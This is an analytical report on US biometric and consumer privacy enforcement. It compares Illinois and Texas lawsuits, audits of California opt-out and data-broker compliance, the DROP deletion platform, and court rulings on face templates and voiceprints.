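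Texas obtained a large sum from Google but little change in the company's practices. Google told ProPublica that the settlement would contain no new restrictions on how it operates, although Bloomberg Law says the company had to update some privacy disclosures. When 40 other states settled location claims against Google for $391.5 million in 2022, they also obtained new disclosures, limits on sharing location data with advertisers and annual compliance reports. Nebraska, which helped lead the case, received $11.9 million, about $6 per resident. Doug Peterson, its attorney general at the time, said money was secondary and the priority was "to stop the bad behavior".

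### How many companies each state reached

Private enforcement was also slow to begin. An Illinois judge approved the first BIPA class settlement in 2016, eight years after the law passed, and it was for only $1.5 million. But people filed more than 2,200 BIPA class actions between 2019 and 2025, while Meta and Google are the only prominent defendants Texas has pursued under its biometric law.

Illinois plaintiffs have sued technology companies too, but most of their suits concern time clocks at ordinary workplaces. A Texas warehouse that scans its workers' fingers without consent appears to have faced a much lower risk of being sued than one in Illinois. An attorney general gains little publicity from such a case, and an outside law firm paid a percentage of the recovery would earn little from it.

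This difference supports private suits only if the extra cases are worth bringing. People who consider a missing consent form a serious violation will think Texas has left most workers unprotected, while those who consider it a technicality will think the state has focused on the two companies that mattered most and spared thousands of small employers.

### Why two states cannot settle the question

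When Texas sued Facebook, the Illinois plaintiffs had already spent more than five years showing that such a case could succeed, and Facebook had paid $650 million. Texas could use that sum as a starting point for negotiations. The Illinois suit may therefore have helped Texas settle faster, and Texas might never have sued without it.

The laws differ in their penalties as well as in who enforces them. The maximum penalty in Texas is at least five times the damages in Illinois. Companies in Texas might have faced far more litigation than those in Illinois if the state had allowed private suits for $25,000 per violation, and Meta might have paid much less if the Texas attorney general could have sought only $1,000.

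Public enforcement depends heavily on who holds office. Paxton's predecessors never used the biometric law, and he had been in office for about seven years before he did. Another attorney general might have sued in 2011 or not at all. Paxton made large technology companies a priority and cited the settlements in his campaign for the U.S. Senate.

The Texas cases were also only partly public enforcement. The state chose the defendants and kept most of the money, but private lawyers did much of the work for a share of the proceeds. Comparing these cases with private lawsuits therefore means comparing private lawyers hired by the state with those hired by victims. That comparison is less informative about an agency such as CalPrivacy, whose salaried staff bring smaller cases and obtain more detailed orders.

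Nobody knows how many companies in Illinois or Texas collect biometric data without consent, so it is impossible to tell whether the 2,200 Illinois suits made violations less common there than in Texas.

### The case for private lawsuits

Law professor Lauren Henry Scholz argues in *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* that government alone cannot police a problem as widespread as the misuse of personal data. Private suits bring in outside money and knowledge, and they can continue when an agency lacks funds or political will. They also force companies to hand over internal documents during discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. Public enforcers can learn from the evidence even if the plaintiff loses. Scholz wants private suits in addition to public enforcement and calls the overlap "productive redundancy".

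Texas strongly supports her point about political will. Its law was in effect throughout the decade in which Facebook recognised Texans' faces, but only the attorney general's office could enforce it.

The Facebook case is weaker evidence that enforcement benefits from what the people affected know. Tag Suggestions was a public feature that showed users its results, so the attorney general did not need a tip to find it. Private knowledge matters more in a workplace, where workers know whether they signed a form and officials do not. For a secret practice such as General Motors' sale of driving data, the people affected may know no more than the regulator.

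Scholz also argues that privacy is a matter of personal dignity, so people should be able to contest a violation themselves instead of waiting for an official to do it. Illinois gave its residents that right, but Texas did not. In a large class action, however, a few people represent millions, and the others can do little more than object, opt out or claim a payment. In the Facebook case, 78% of the class did not file a claim. Scholz's argument better fits an individual suit by someone whose intimate images have spread online, the kind of case in which she gives dignity the most weight.

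Frazier argues for enforcement by attorneys general, who can form coalitions across party lines, warn the public about new threats and act before anyone suffers a loss. California's attorney general, for example, settled with the reproductive-health app Glow over weak safeguards that had not led to any known breach. An attorney general also does not need to find a plaintiff with standing or persuade a judge to certify a class. Frazier accepts that many offices lack staff and technical experts and that few people think to report problems to them.

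### The case against private lawsuits

Brennan (2019), a lawyer who advises companies, makes the business case against private suits in *Ill-Suited*, a paper for the legal institute of the US Chamber of Commerce. Brennan argues that private suits produce conflicting rulings across courts, reward lawyers more than victims, and extract settlements from companies that have caused no measurable harm. In this view, expert agencies can explain what a law requires and match each penalty to the seriousness of the violation.

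Critics are partly right that private lawsuits produce conflicting rulings. Judges disagreed about whether BIPA's 2024 damages cap applied to old cases, and companies spent years not knowing what a violation would cost. But Illinois courts also settled many questions about the law. Texas companies have faced fewer contradictory rulings mostly because Texas has had fewer rulings of any kind, and its case against Meta settled before trial.

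The other objections also apply to Texas. Its attorney general did not have to show that Texans had lost money, and the $1.4 billion was no more closely tied to measured harm than the Illinois settlement. The state's lawyers took a smaller percentage of the settlement than those in Illinois but earned about the same per hour. Texans received no direct payment, while an Illinois user who filled in a short form could expect at least $345.

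Brennan is more persuasive about matching penalties to fault. The federal health privacy law, which only public bodies enforce, had four levels of penalty in 2019. They ranged from at least $100 for a violation the organisation did not know about to $50,000 for deliberate neglect that it failed to correct, with annual limits at each level. BIPA has only two levels, and Texas sets only a maximum. A legislature could also write more levels into a law that allows private suits, so Brennan's point supports better penalties more than it supports public enforcement.

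### Cohen's criticism of both

The legal scholar Julie Cohen considers the choice between private and public lawsuits a distraction. In the Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law*, she argues that both respond after the fact to specific violations by individual companies, while much of the harm comes from systems in which many companies exchange data about millions of people. Punishing one company for unusual conduct can make other companies' ordinary conduct look acceptable. If the conduct is profitable and hard to see from outside, the company can treat the occasional penalty as an operating expense.

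The timing of both Facebook cases supports Cohen. Facebook ran the feature for about ten years, and Texas did not sue until after the company had announced its end. But the Illinois suit changed the system's design, which Cohen thinks lawsuits seldom do. Illinois residents won a new default setting for users worldwide, probably because changing it everywhere was simpler for Facebook.

Facebook's face tagging was also unusually easy to change through a lawsuit, because one company controlled the photos, the software and the settings. A lawsuit against one company would change online advertising much less, because a person's data may pass through an app, an advertising network and several data brokers. Cohen's argument is stronger for that kind of system.

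She proposes three other tools. The first would require large platforms to police the smaller companies that depend on them, for example by limiting the data an app can collect through the platform's software. Regulators could also make companies give up the profits from a violation and use part of the money to fund oversight. Senior executives who undermine the rules could become personally liable.

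Taking away the profit would not deter a company unless it was certain to be caught. If the chance of a penalty were one in four, the penalty would have to be at least four times the gain. Personal liability could help because executives can't treat their own losses as a company expense.

### Hybrid designs

Ormerod proposes in *Privacy Qui Tam* that private individuals should be able to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. These qui tam lawsuits date from thirteenth-century England, and the first US Congress passed several laws that allowed them. Ormerod argues that they avoid the main weaknesses of both public enforcement and ordinary private lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission brings only about ten privacy cases a year, while private plaintiffs must overcome arbitration clauses, standing rules and class certification.

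A qui tam plaintiff asserts the government's claim and seeks the penalty the government could have sought. The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted that such plaintiffs have standing even if they have suffered no injury. They do not need to certify a class, because the claim belongs to the public. A well-drafted law can also prevent a company from using its terms of service to force the case into arbitration. Ormerod warns that the drafting matters, because suits under a California employment law with a similar mechanism still face some of the obstacles that private suits face.

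Texas's contracts with outside firms resemble a qui tam law. Private lawyers took the financial risk and received about a tenth of the Meta settlement. The main difference is that Attorney General Ken Paxton decided which firms could take part and whom they could sue. Under a qui tam law, anyone could have sued Facebook in 2011 without waiting for the attorney general.

The proposal has two likely drawbacks. Plaintiffs who receive a share of the penalties may still prefer easy cases about paperwork, as happened in Illinois. They may also care more about the money than about changing the company's practices. Darren McCarty, who led civil litigation in Paxton's office before reporting him to the FBI, said private lawyers working for a share of a settlement have that incentive. A qui tam law could reduce the problem by also rewarding plaintiffs for court orders that require such changes.

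A legislature could instead allow ordinary private suits only against large companies. In Illinois, that limit would have preserved the cases against Facebook and Google and removed most of those against small employers. Scholz thinks it suits the aim of supporting public enforcement, because large companies can best afford litigation. But it conflicts with her argument about dignity, since a worker could not sue a small firm that took their fingerprint.

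California comes close to limiting private suits to serious harm by allowing them only over certain data breaches. A serious-harm limit in Illinois would have blocked most time-clock cases, but probably also the Facebook case, because users had lost control of their face data without losing money. Such a limit therefore works badly for violations that affect millions of people slightly, or for dangerous conduct that has not yet injured anyone.

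A law could also require plaintiffs to submit their claims to the attorney general first. The attorney general could then take over the case, stop it, or let the plaintiff continue. The federal False Claims Act, a qui tam law on fraud against the government, works similarly. Complaints under the act stay secret for at least 60 days while officials decide whether to join.

Such a review could remove weak cases and prevent conflicting ones, but it would take staff. With 427 class actions in 2024, the Illinois attorney general would have had to assess about eight a week. The law must also specify what happens if the office does not respond in time. If the suit can then go ahead, an understaffed office will remove few weak cases. If the suit needs the office's approval, an attorney general unwilling to enforce the law can also prevent everyone else from enforcing it.

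## What companies changed and how well they complied

A company facing a new privacy law can change what it does with people's data, add paperwork and carry on as before, or keep a product out of the state. Companies have done all three in response to Illinois's BIPA. California is too large a market for most companies to leave, and they have responded to the CCPA mainly with new privacy policies and opt-out tools. Researchers have tested these on thousands of websites and hundreds of data brokers.

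### Consent forms in Illinois workplaces

An employer can comply with BIPA through paperwork alone, using consent forms to inform workers while still taking their fingerprints. White Castle reportedly introduced these forms only in 2018 and Richelieu Foods only in 2020, close to the rise in lawsuits.

The evidence on employers is thin. Court records identify companies accused of skipping the forms but contain little about companies that handed the forms out, went back to swipe cards or never bought a biometric clock. The 65% fall in new lawsuits in 2025 is weak evidence of better compliance, because smaller awards could explain it just as well. A survey of Illinois employers and similar ones in a neighbouring state would be more informative than another count of lawsuits.

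Some lawsuits changed what companies did with the data. Facebook's settlement, for instance, made it turn off face recognition for users who had not opted in.

### Products withheld from Illinois

Several companies offer products or features in other states but not in Illinois. Sony's robot dog Aibo learns to recognise its owners' faces, and Sony does not sell it there. Google's Nest cameras can identify familiar people at the door, but not in Illinois. In January 2018 Google's Arts & Culture app began matching users' selfies with museum portraits, except in Illinois and Texas. Amazon's Ring also excluded both states when it added face recognition to its doorbells in late 2025.

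Texas had not yet brought a case under its biometric law when Google excluded the state in 2018, but the maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation may have been enough to deter the company from offering a novelty there. Google still grouped faces in its Photos app, and Facebook still suggested tags, in the same two states. Companies seem more willing to withhold a minor new feature than to remove one that many customers already use.

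The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), which opposes BIPA, complains that the law makes consumers "miss out on the latest tech gadget or fun app". That fairly describes the selfie app, whose users could have agreed to a scan before taking a picture. But a doorbell camera also scans neighbours and delivery drivers, and Amazon has no practical way to get a written release from everyone who walks up to a house. If the legislature meant what it wrote about consent, the law is working as intended when it keeps that feature out of Illinois.

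### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, the face-search company in the *Thornley* case, had copied billions of photographs from websites and turned the faces into a searchable database, mostly for the police. It could not comply with BIPA by adding notices and consent forms, because it had no contact with the people in the pictures. In 2020, with several BIPA suits pending, the company said it would stop serving private businesses and close its Illinois accounts.

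The American Civil Liberties Union and several other groups sued Clearview in an Illinois court that year, seeking an order against the company instead of damages. The May 2022 settlement bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals anywhere in the country access to its database. Clearview also agreed to deny access to police and other public bodies in Illinois for five years, and to let residents of the state ask it to block searches for their faces. It admitted no wrongdoing and continued to serve federal agencies and police forces in other states.

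A separate class action in federal court sought damages, but Clearview had far less money than BIPA allows plaintiffs to recover. In March 2025, a judge approved a settlement that gives the class a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at Clearview's January 2024 valuation. The class would receive cash if, for example, Clearview was sold or went public. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the deal placed no new limits on Clearview's conduct.

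Critics of the later settlement had a point, although the earlier one already restricted sales. The people whose faces Clearview took without consent now benefit when it sells more face searches, because their stake in the company becomes more valuable. The groups that asked for no damages did more to change how Clearview operates.

### What California websites publish and what they do

The CCPA applies only to some businesses, so researchers can compare websites it covers with those it does not. In *PrivAudit*, Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026) examined 602 covered sites and 396 others in mid-2025. They used a language model to read the privacy policies, and its answers matched human labels 97% of the time. They also visited each site from California with an automated browser and counted the targeting cookies, small files that advertisers use to recognise a visitor.

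| | Covered by the CCPA | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Policy explains how to opt out | 77% | 57% |
| Policy explains the right to delete | 86% | 69% |
| Policy promises to honour Global Privacy Control | 29% | 13% |
| Median number of targeting cookies on a first visit | 3 | 3 |
| Fall in targeting cookies with Global Privacy Control on | 55% | 56% |

Sites covered by the law published much more about people's rights than other sites did, but tracked visitors about as much. Only 46% of large organisations exempt from the law, such as non-profits and government agencies, explained how to opt out, so the difference in policies is not only due to covered companies being larger.

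The cookie counts are harder to interpret. A cookie does not prove a violation, because the CCPA permits cookies and lets a site share data with a supplier that is contractually barred from using it for other purposes. The law may also have changed sites it does not cover. About 43% of those sites' policies mention the CCPA, and a company that sells advertising software may build in a response to Global Privacy Control for all its customers. If so, the similar figures for covered and uncovered sites understate the law's effect.

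It is more worrying when a site claims to honour Global Privacy Control but does not. Dawoud and colleagues had cookie data for 151 covered sites that made this claim. On 43 of them (28%), the signal did not reduce the number of targeting cookies. An ordinary ad blocker, which needs no cooperation from the website, removed 83% of targeting cookies on covered sites.

### Opting out by hand

*Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) tested the whole opt-out procedure on 330 popular sites in March 2024. One researcher submitted the requests under an invented California identity, recorded every click, and followed up on emails for two months.

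The sites resolved 74% of the requests. The researchers could not submit a request on 37 sites, usually because the page was broken, gave only vague instructions or told them to phone or email. They submitted another 48 requests that either failed or, more often, had an unclear outcome. The rules in 2024 did not require sites to confirm an opt-out, so the other 26% were not necessarily all violations.

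Where the request went through, 61% of sites required personal details. Nearly a quarter asked for a street address. About 24% made users confirm their identity by phone or email, which the rules forbid for opt-outs, and 19% took at least nine clicks. Some of the details may have been necessary, since a shop that holds a customer's postal address cannot find that customer's record from a browser alone.

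The study probably overstates how well websites comply, because it included only sites that already displayed an opt-out link. Of the 1,000 popular sites the researchers started with, 458 had no such link, though the law does not cover all of those. The fake identity also made success easier in one respect, because the researchers counted a request as resolved when a site replied that it had no matching record, which happened 51 times.

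Tran and colleagues see signs of improvement, because volunteers in an earlier Consumer Reports study got only 40% of their requests resolved. But that study concentrated on data brokers, which have less reason than retailers to please the public. The difference may reflect the type of business more than improvement over time.

California has since tightened its rule on confirmation, requiring websites from January 2026 to tell visitors that they have honoured their Global Privacy Control signal. Grigsby (2026), a web designer, found in the review *GPC Opt Out* that many sites did this through confusing cookie banners, and wondered whether the confusion was deliberate. Users can see when a confirmation is missing and complain, but a site can display one while its advertisers keep tracking them.

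### What happens to a browser's opt-out signal

When a visitor opts out through Global Privacy Control, the browser sends a signal to the website. The website records the choice in a consent string, a short code designed by the advertising industry. Advertisers on the page are supposed to read the string and stop selling or sharing the visitor's data, but the opt-out can fail if the website doesn't record it or an advertiser ignores the string.

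In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) followed the signal across 7,896 popular websites, which they crawled four times from California between August and November 2025. The first crawl sent no opt-out and served as a baseline. The second used Global Privacy Control, the third used the sites' own consent tools, and the fourth inserted opted-out strings directly into the pages.

On sites that used the industry's system, 82.7% of advertisers never received a consent string, which means that most had no working channel through which a string could reach them. The figure does not measure ignored opt-outs, because it comes from the baseline crawl, in which nobody had opted out. Some advertisers may learn of an opt-out in another format, but most do not appear to check. When the researchers sent opt-outs, about 69% of the advertisers that ran code on the pages never checked for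 Global Privacy Control or either type of string.

Aziz and Wilson also counted tracking pixels, invisible images that report a visit to an outside company. Depending on the method, 57% to 64% of sites loaded fewer pixels after an opt-out, only 5% to 7% stopped loading them altogether, and 29% to 38% loaded as many as before or more. Some of the remaining tracking may be legal because the companies receiving the data work under contracts that restrict its use, but outsiders cannot see which companies have such contracts.

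The sites' own consent tools passed on opt-outs more reliably than Global Privacy Control, a browser setting meant to spare users from opting out on every site.

A 2026 audit by webXray was harsher, alleging "industrial-scale noncompliance" with the signal, PYMNTS reported. The company has an interest in that conclusion. It markets its auditing tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

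### Change over time

*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best repeated measurement. The researchers visited the same 11,708 sites three times and checked whether each site's consent strings and similar records switched to "opted out" when the browser sent the signal. Only about a third of the sites that seemed to sell or share data had any such record to check. The table adds an older result that Hausladen and colleagues cite and the later one from Aziz and Wilson.

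| Date | Share honouring the signal | Sites measured |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 12% | Sites with a "Do Not Sell" link |
| December 2023 | 44% | 3,226 with at least one readable record |
| February 2024 | 43% | 3,402 with at least one readable record |
| April 2024 | 45% | 3,566 with at least one readable record |
| August 2025 | 47% | About 1,100 to 1,300 with an industry consent string |

The large rise came between August 2022, when the 12% rate was measured, and December 2023. California announced the Sephora penalty, the first for ignoring the signal, that same August, and the expanded CCPA took effect in January 2023. Either could have contributed, but the samples also differ, so the true rise may be smaller than the measured one.

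Compliance then barely changed for almost two years. California's enforcers announced four more cases between April 2024 and August 2025, but the share of sites honouring the signal stayed under half. The one clear improvement was in the newer type of consent string, which 15% of sites set correctly in April 2024 and 47% in August 2025. The industry introduced that string only in 2023, so many sites were probably still installing it when it was first measured. All these figures predate the 2026 cases.

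Websites responded more quickly to a change in the law that, from 2023, let them drop the "Do Not Sell" link if they honoured automatic opt-out signals. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (Charatan and Birrell, 2023) found that more sites honoured one such signal, Global Privacy Control, after the change, but nearly a quarter of the leading sites that had displayed the link ended up with no opt-out method. Some of those sites may no longer have been covered by the law, because the same amendment doubled one of its size thresholds to 100,000 people. Others seem to have dropped the link without honouring the signals.

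### Requests to data brokers

Data brokers are harder to deal with than websites because most people do not know which brokers hold their data. Between October and December 2025, Van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues tried to contact all 535 brokers registered in California (*Let My Data Go*, 2026). They managed to send 322 deletion requests in the name of one invented person and 358 opt-out requests in the name of another.

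Only 97 brokers (30%) reported what they had done about the deletion request. The rest did not answer, although the law requires a response within 45 days. For the opt-out requests, 22% of brokers tried to verify the person's identity, which the rules forbid, and another 39% asked for more information than they seemed to need.

The 70% figure may overstate how many brokers failed to respond. Three-quarters of the deletion requests went through web forms, and many brokers may have treated the "thank you for your submission" page as their answer. That would be legitimate if the broker deleted the data at once and said so, but the researchers could not tell whether this happened. About 80 requests went by email, which has no such page, and most of those also received no reply. So even if every confirmation page counts as an answer, more than 40 brokers, or about one in eight, failed to respond.

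Brokers might also have ignored the requests because they suspected that the people did not exist. An earlier study by some of the same researchers makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. It used a real person's details to request that person's data from brokers, and over 40% of them did not respond.

In other ways the study makes brokers look more compliant than they were. The 70% figure excludes 45 brokers that gave no way to request deletion, 33 whose deletion forms did not work, and 85 that demanded information the researchers could not or would not invent, such as a Social Security number.

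About eight brokers replied that they had deleted the data of a person who had never existed. Three began sending marketing emails to the invented people, which the law prohibits, and one attached to its reply a sample of its records that included real people.

The two students who sent the requests spent about 45 hours on them in total. Few Californians would spend that long, and the brokers' own reports suggest that few do. Close to 150 of about 570 brokers said they had not received a single deletion request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. The pages for making requests can also be hard to find. Reporters found 35 brokers that had published the deletion page the law requires but included code that kept it out of Google's search results, according to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026).

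### One request to every broker

California's Delete Act replaces those hundreds of requests with one. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. The system works as follows:

1. A resident enters details such as a name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number. This takes less than ten minutes, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026).
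2. DROP hashes the details, which means it converts them into codes that are hard to turn back into the originals.
3. Each broker downloads the codes at least every 45 days and compares them with its own records.
4. If it finds a match, it has 45 days to delete the data, apart from data the law lets it keep. If it cannot resolve a request, it must at least stop selling the person's data.
5. The broker reports the result through DROP and keeps a list of people whose data it may not collect or resell again, as JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* explains.

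The penalty for ignoring requests is $200 per request per day, according to Benesch's *The Era of Centralized Deletion Is Here* (2025). A broker that ignored all 600,000 waiting requests could in theory owe $120 million a day. CalPrivacy is unlikely to collect that much, but the potential penalty is far larger than any fine it has imposed for a broken opt-out.

More than 242,000 people had submitted requests through the system by late February, according to White's *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement*. The total passed 300,000 by June and 600,000 by 24 November.

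The first results look good. *The Fine Print* (Tobin, 2026) quotes CalPrivacy's announcements that brokers had made an average of more than 200 deletions per user, and that at least one broker had deleted data for 99.9% of users. Over 600 brokers receive each request, so about a third of them found and removed something. The rest may have had no record, claimed an exemption or not yet replied, since a result can take 90 days to appear.

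However, the brokers report these figures themselves, choosing one of five statuses for each request: deleted, exempted, opted out, record not found or pending. Tobin points out that "deleted" covers only data without an exemption, so a broker can truthfully report a deletion and still hold a file on the person. A dishonest broker could report "record not found" and delete nothing.

The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers in June to help test whether brokers comply. In mid-November, van Kempen and colleagues still described compliance as unknown. They suggest waiting 6 to 12 months after August before assessing the system. To test deletion requests in general, they propose having real people submit them and later ask the same brokers for a copy of their data. This would easily expose a broker that sends back data it claimed to have deleted,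 but a broker that also lied in response to the second request would be harder to catch.

DROP has already made it easier for CalPrivacy to detect brokers that don't comply. When a broker failed to answer a deletion request in 2025, the person who sent it might not have complained. Brokers now have to report through DROP, which CalPrivacy runs, so the agency can see when a report is missing.

### Whether companies obey the duties that outsiders can check

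Taken together, the studies suggest that companies comply more often with duties that outsiders can check than with duties that concern their internal systems. The evidence is limited because the studies cover different kinds of business.

| Duty | Who can check it | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the right to delete | Anyone who reads the policy | 86% of covered sites |
| Explain how to opt out | Anyone who reads the policy | 77% of covered sites |
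| Accept opt-outs without an identity check | The person opting out | About 76% of sites and at most 78% of brokers |
| Complete an opt-out request | The person opting out, in part | 74% of sites |
| Register a Global Privacy Control signal | Someone with testing software | 43% to 47% of sites |
| Answer a deletion request | The person who asked | 30% of brokers, or up to about 87% if confirmation pages count |
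| Actually delete the data | The company or an auditor | Unknown |

The last row is the weakest part of the argument. Outsiders cannot measure how often a company meets a hidden duty, so the claim that companies comply less often with hidden duties rests on the cases that came to light. General Motors' secret sale of driving data became public after years, but enforcers do not announce which companies they investigated and found to be honest.

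The law firm Freshfields notes that the public can test whether a company meets its duty to honour the Global Privacy Control signal, unlike its duties to assess risks or secure data. More than half of the measured sites still failed. Because the test needs special software, it evidently does little to deter violations until an enforcer employs people to run it.

Cost may explain compliance as much as visibility does, because the duties that are easy to see also tend to be cheap. Adding a paragraph to a privacy policy costs almost nothing, while cutting off advertisers reduces revenue. The ban on identity checks helps separate the two explanations. Everyone who opts out can see whether a company obeys it, and the company can comply by deleting a question from a form, yet nearly a quarter of websites and brokers broke it. Some may gain from keeping the question, because the extra step discourages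 people from opting out.

The only people who could see those violations could do nothing but complain, whereas an Illinois worker who never received a consent form can sue. The risk of being found out does little to deter a company if the person who finds the violation cannot start a case.

Some duties can be checked only from inside the company, because users cannot see whether it has complied. From 2028, the Delete Act will require every registered data broker to undergo an independent audit every three years, in addition to CalPrivacy's own audits. An auditor can search a broker's database for a person's record after a deletion request, which neither that person nor a web crawler can do.

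## Applying older laws to newer technology

When Illinois legislators passed BIPA in 2008, they were thinking of shoppers who paid with a fingerprint. People now sue under it over photo apps that group pictures by face, websites that let customers try on glasses virtually, and AI models trained on recorded voices. Courts can decide whether the existing law covers a new product, the legislature can amend it, or an agency can write new regulations.

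| Route | Question | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can a voice message count as a voiceprint? | Lawsuit, August 2023 | No final answer | More than 3 years so far |
| Legislature | Does BIPA allow damages for every scan? | Court ruling, February 2023 | Amendment, August 2024 | 18 months |
| Agency | What must California companies do when software makes decisions about people? | Ballot measure, November 2020 | Duties begin January 2027 | Just over 6 years |

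The comparison makes the legislature look faster than it was, because the count starts with the ruling that made the problem urgent. By then, employers had already faced large numbers of suits for about four years. Courts cannot choose their timing either, because they rule only when someone sues and the case does not settle first. Yew and Xiang (2022) point out in *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* that most companies settle BIPA cases before a judge reaches the technical questions.

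### When a set of numbers identifies a face

BIPA covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but does not define a scan. Face recognition software usually works in four steps:

1. It finds a face in the picture.
2. It marks the positions of features such as the eyes and nose. Yew and Xiang describe systems that use as few as five of these points, called landmarks, and others that use more than 90.
3. It lines the face up using the landmarks and converts it into a list of numbers, called a face template.
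4. It measures the distance between two templates. If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the software treats the two faces as the same person.

A template can identify a person only when software matches it to another template that has a name attached. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of strangers. In a phone album of 200 people, a new face would produce 0.002 false matches on average, so a match is almost certainly right. Among the 12.8 million residents of Illinois, the same face would produce about 128 false matches. The same template can therefore single out a person in one collection but not in another.

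The first dispute was over photographs, which BIPA excludes. Google argued that face templates computed from photographs were excluded too. In 2017 a federal judge in Chicago disagreed, because the act covers a scan of face geometry however the company makes it. If Google had won, the act would have covered little beyond machines that scan people in person.

In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a man who did not use Facebook sued because Meta had computed "face signatures" from pictures his friends uploaded. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta because the evidence showed that the signatures could not identify a person. But according to a January 2025 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Ninth Circuit also endorsed the principle that BIPA applies to a company that could identify people from its scans, even if it never does.

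Facebook had paid $650 million over the same feature three years earlier. The difference is probably that Facebook had stored templates linked to its users' accounts, which the software could use for matching, but had no template for a non-user.

### The eyewear try-on tool

Online shops use virtual try-on tools to show customers how glasses or make-up would look on them. To place glasses on a face, the software needs the positions of the eyes, nose and ears, but not the person's identity. A shop could therefore argue, as Meta did in *Zellmer*, that its measurements do not identify anyone. *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* (Maatman and Zmick, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the court let hundreds of thousands of people who had used Amazon's try-on tool sue as a class.

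Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses meant to relieve eye strain from screens, accepted that BIPA covers information about faces but relied on the act's health care exemption, which has two parts. The first exempts information captured from a patient in a health care setting. An Illinois appeals court ruled in September 2024 that this part did not apply because an online shop is not such a setting, according to Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*. When another customer sued in federal court, Gunnar turned to the second part, which exempts information collected for health care treatment under the federal health privacy law, HIPAA. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case.

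The Seventh Circuit reversed that decision on 10 July 2026 in *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC* (2026). It found three problems:

- The trial judge had taken Gunnar's word that its glasses relieve eye strain, which is a matter for evidence.
- Gunnar collected the face data to show customers how the glasses would look. Even if the glasses treat something, their appearance does not.
- The exemption refers to care "under" HIPAA, which implies that the company must follow HIPAA's own rules on consent and confidentiality. Nothing in the complaint showed that Gunnar did.

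The court compared Gunnar's glasses to $5 drugstore sunglasses, which may rest the eyes but are not medical treatment. It did not finally decide the case, and Gunnar can still try to prove that its tool helped prescription glasses fit. In 2025 a New Jersey federal judge similarly refused to apply the health exemption to a skincare company whose AI assessed customers' faces. Privacy World reports that the tool's users were not patients because no medical professional was involved.

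These cases took years without settling whether a try-on tool's measurements can identify anyone.

### Samsung and data kept on a phone

The Gallery app that comes installed on Samsung phones scans every picture for faces, computes a template for each face and groups matching photographs. Customers sued, saying that they could not turn this off and that Samsung never asked for consent. The templates stayed on the phone, so the question was whether Samsung possessed or collected them by supplying the software.

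Judges disagreed about whether a company that makes a tool is responsible for the biometric data it collects. In 2021 a federal judge in southern Illinois let a suit over Apple's Photos app continue because users allegedly could not delete or control the face data. Other courts distinguished between making a tool and using it. An Illinois appeals court, for instance, ruled in 2022 that people who unlock an iPhone with a fingerprint are collecting their own data.

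On 7 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit sided with the second group in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*. BIPA does not define "possession", "collect" or "capture", so the judges consulted dictionaries and earlier Illinois rulings and concluded that each word requires some control over the data. The customers had not alleged that Samsung could see, change or use their templates. The app let users back up photographs to Samsung's servers, but the judges would not assume that the templates were backed up too.

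The court compared the phone to a camera lucida, an old optical device that projects an image onto paper for an artist to trace. The device's maker does not possess the portraits an artist draws with it. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an artist chooses each subject, while Samsung's app automatically computes templates from every face, including those of friends and passers-by. The court conceded that the example might stretch BIPA beyond its limits.

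The result is easier to defend than the comparison. A company that cannot reach the data cannot sell it or lose it in a breach of its own servers, which were the dangers legislators described in 2008. The ruling also gives companies a reason to keep face data on users' devices. But customers have to describe how the software handles data before they can demand the company's internal documents, which makes a hidden transfer hard to challenge. The court acknowledged this imbalance but thought patents and other public documents gave plaintiffs enough information.

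Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026) describes the decision as a departure from a trend of expansive readings. The trial judge had also ruled that the data must be able to identify a specific person, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Illinois Federal Judge Delivers Another Win For BIPA Defendants*, but the appeals court assumed that the templates qualified as biometric identifiers and left open what counts as one. The decision also does not protect every photo app. Seven weeks later, the judge in the Apple case held that Apple controls encrypted face data on its servers.

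### Meta and voice recordings

Software can turn a voice recording into a voiceprint, much as it turns a photograph into a face template. The voiceprint is a set of numbers that distinguishes one speaker from others and stays similar whenever the same person speaks. Amazon's Alexa Voice ID is an easy case because its purpose is to recognise who is talking. Legal Newsline reports that a judge said a class action over it could include nearly 1.2 million Illinois users.

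Natalie Delgado, who sent voice messages and made calls through Facebook Messenger, sued Meta in August 2023, alleging that it had collected her voiceprint without consent. Meta replied that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify her. In May 2026 Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case before trial. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, she wrote that what mattered was whether Meta could identify Delgado from her voice data, and she found enough evidence for a jury to consider, including evidence of systems that link recordings to accounts and estimate who a user is.

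Meta then asked for an immediate appeal. It argued that a recording does not become a voiceprint just because a company has the technology to convert it into data that could identify the speaker when combined with other data, according to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). Illston refused in July, saying *Zellmer* already supplied the legal standard, MLex reported.

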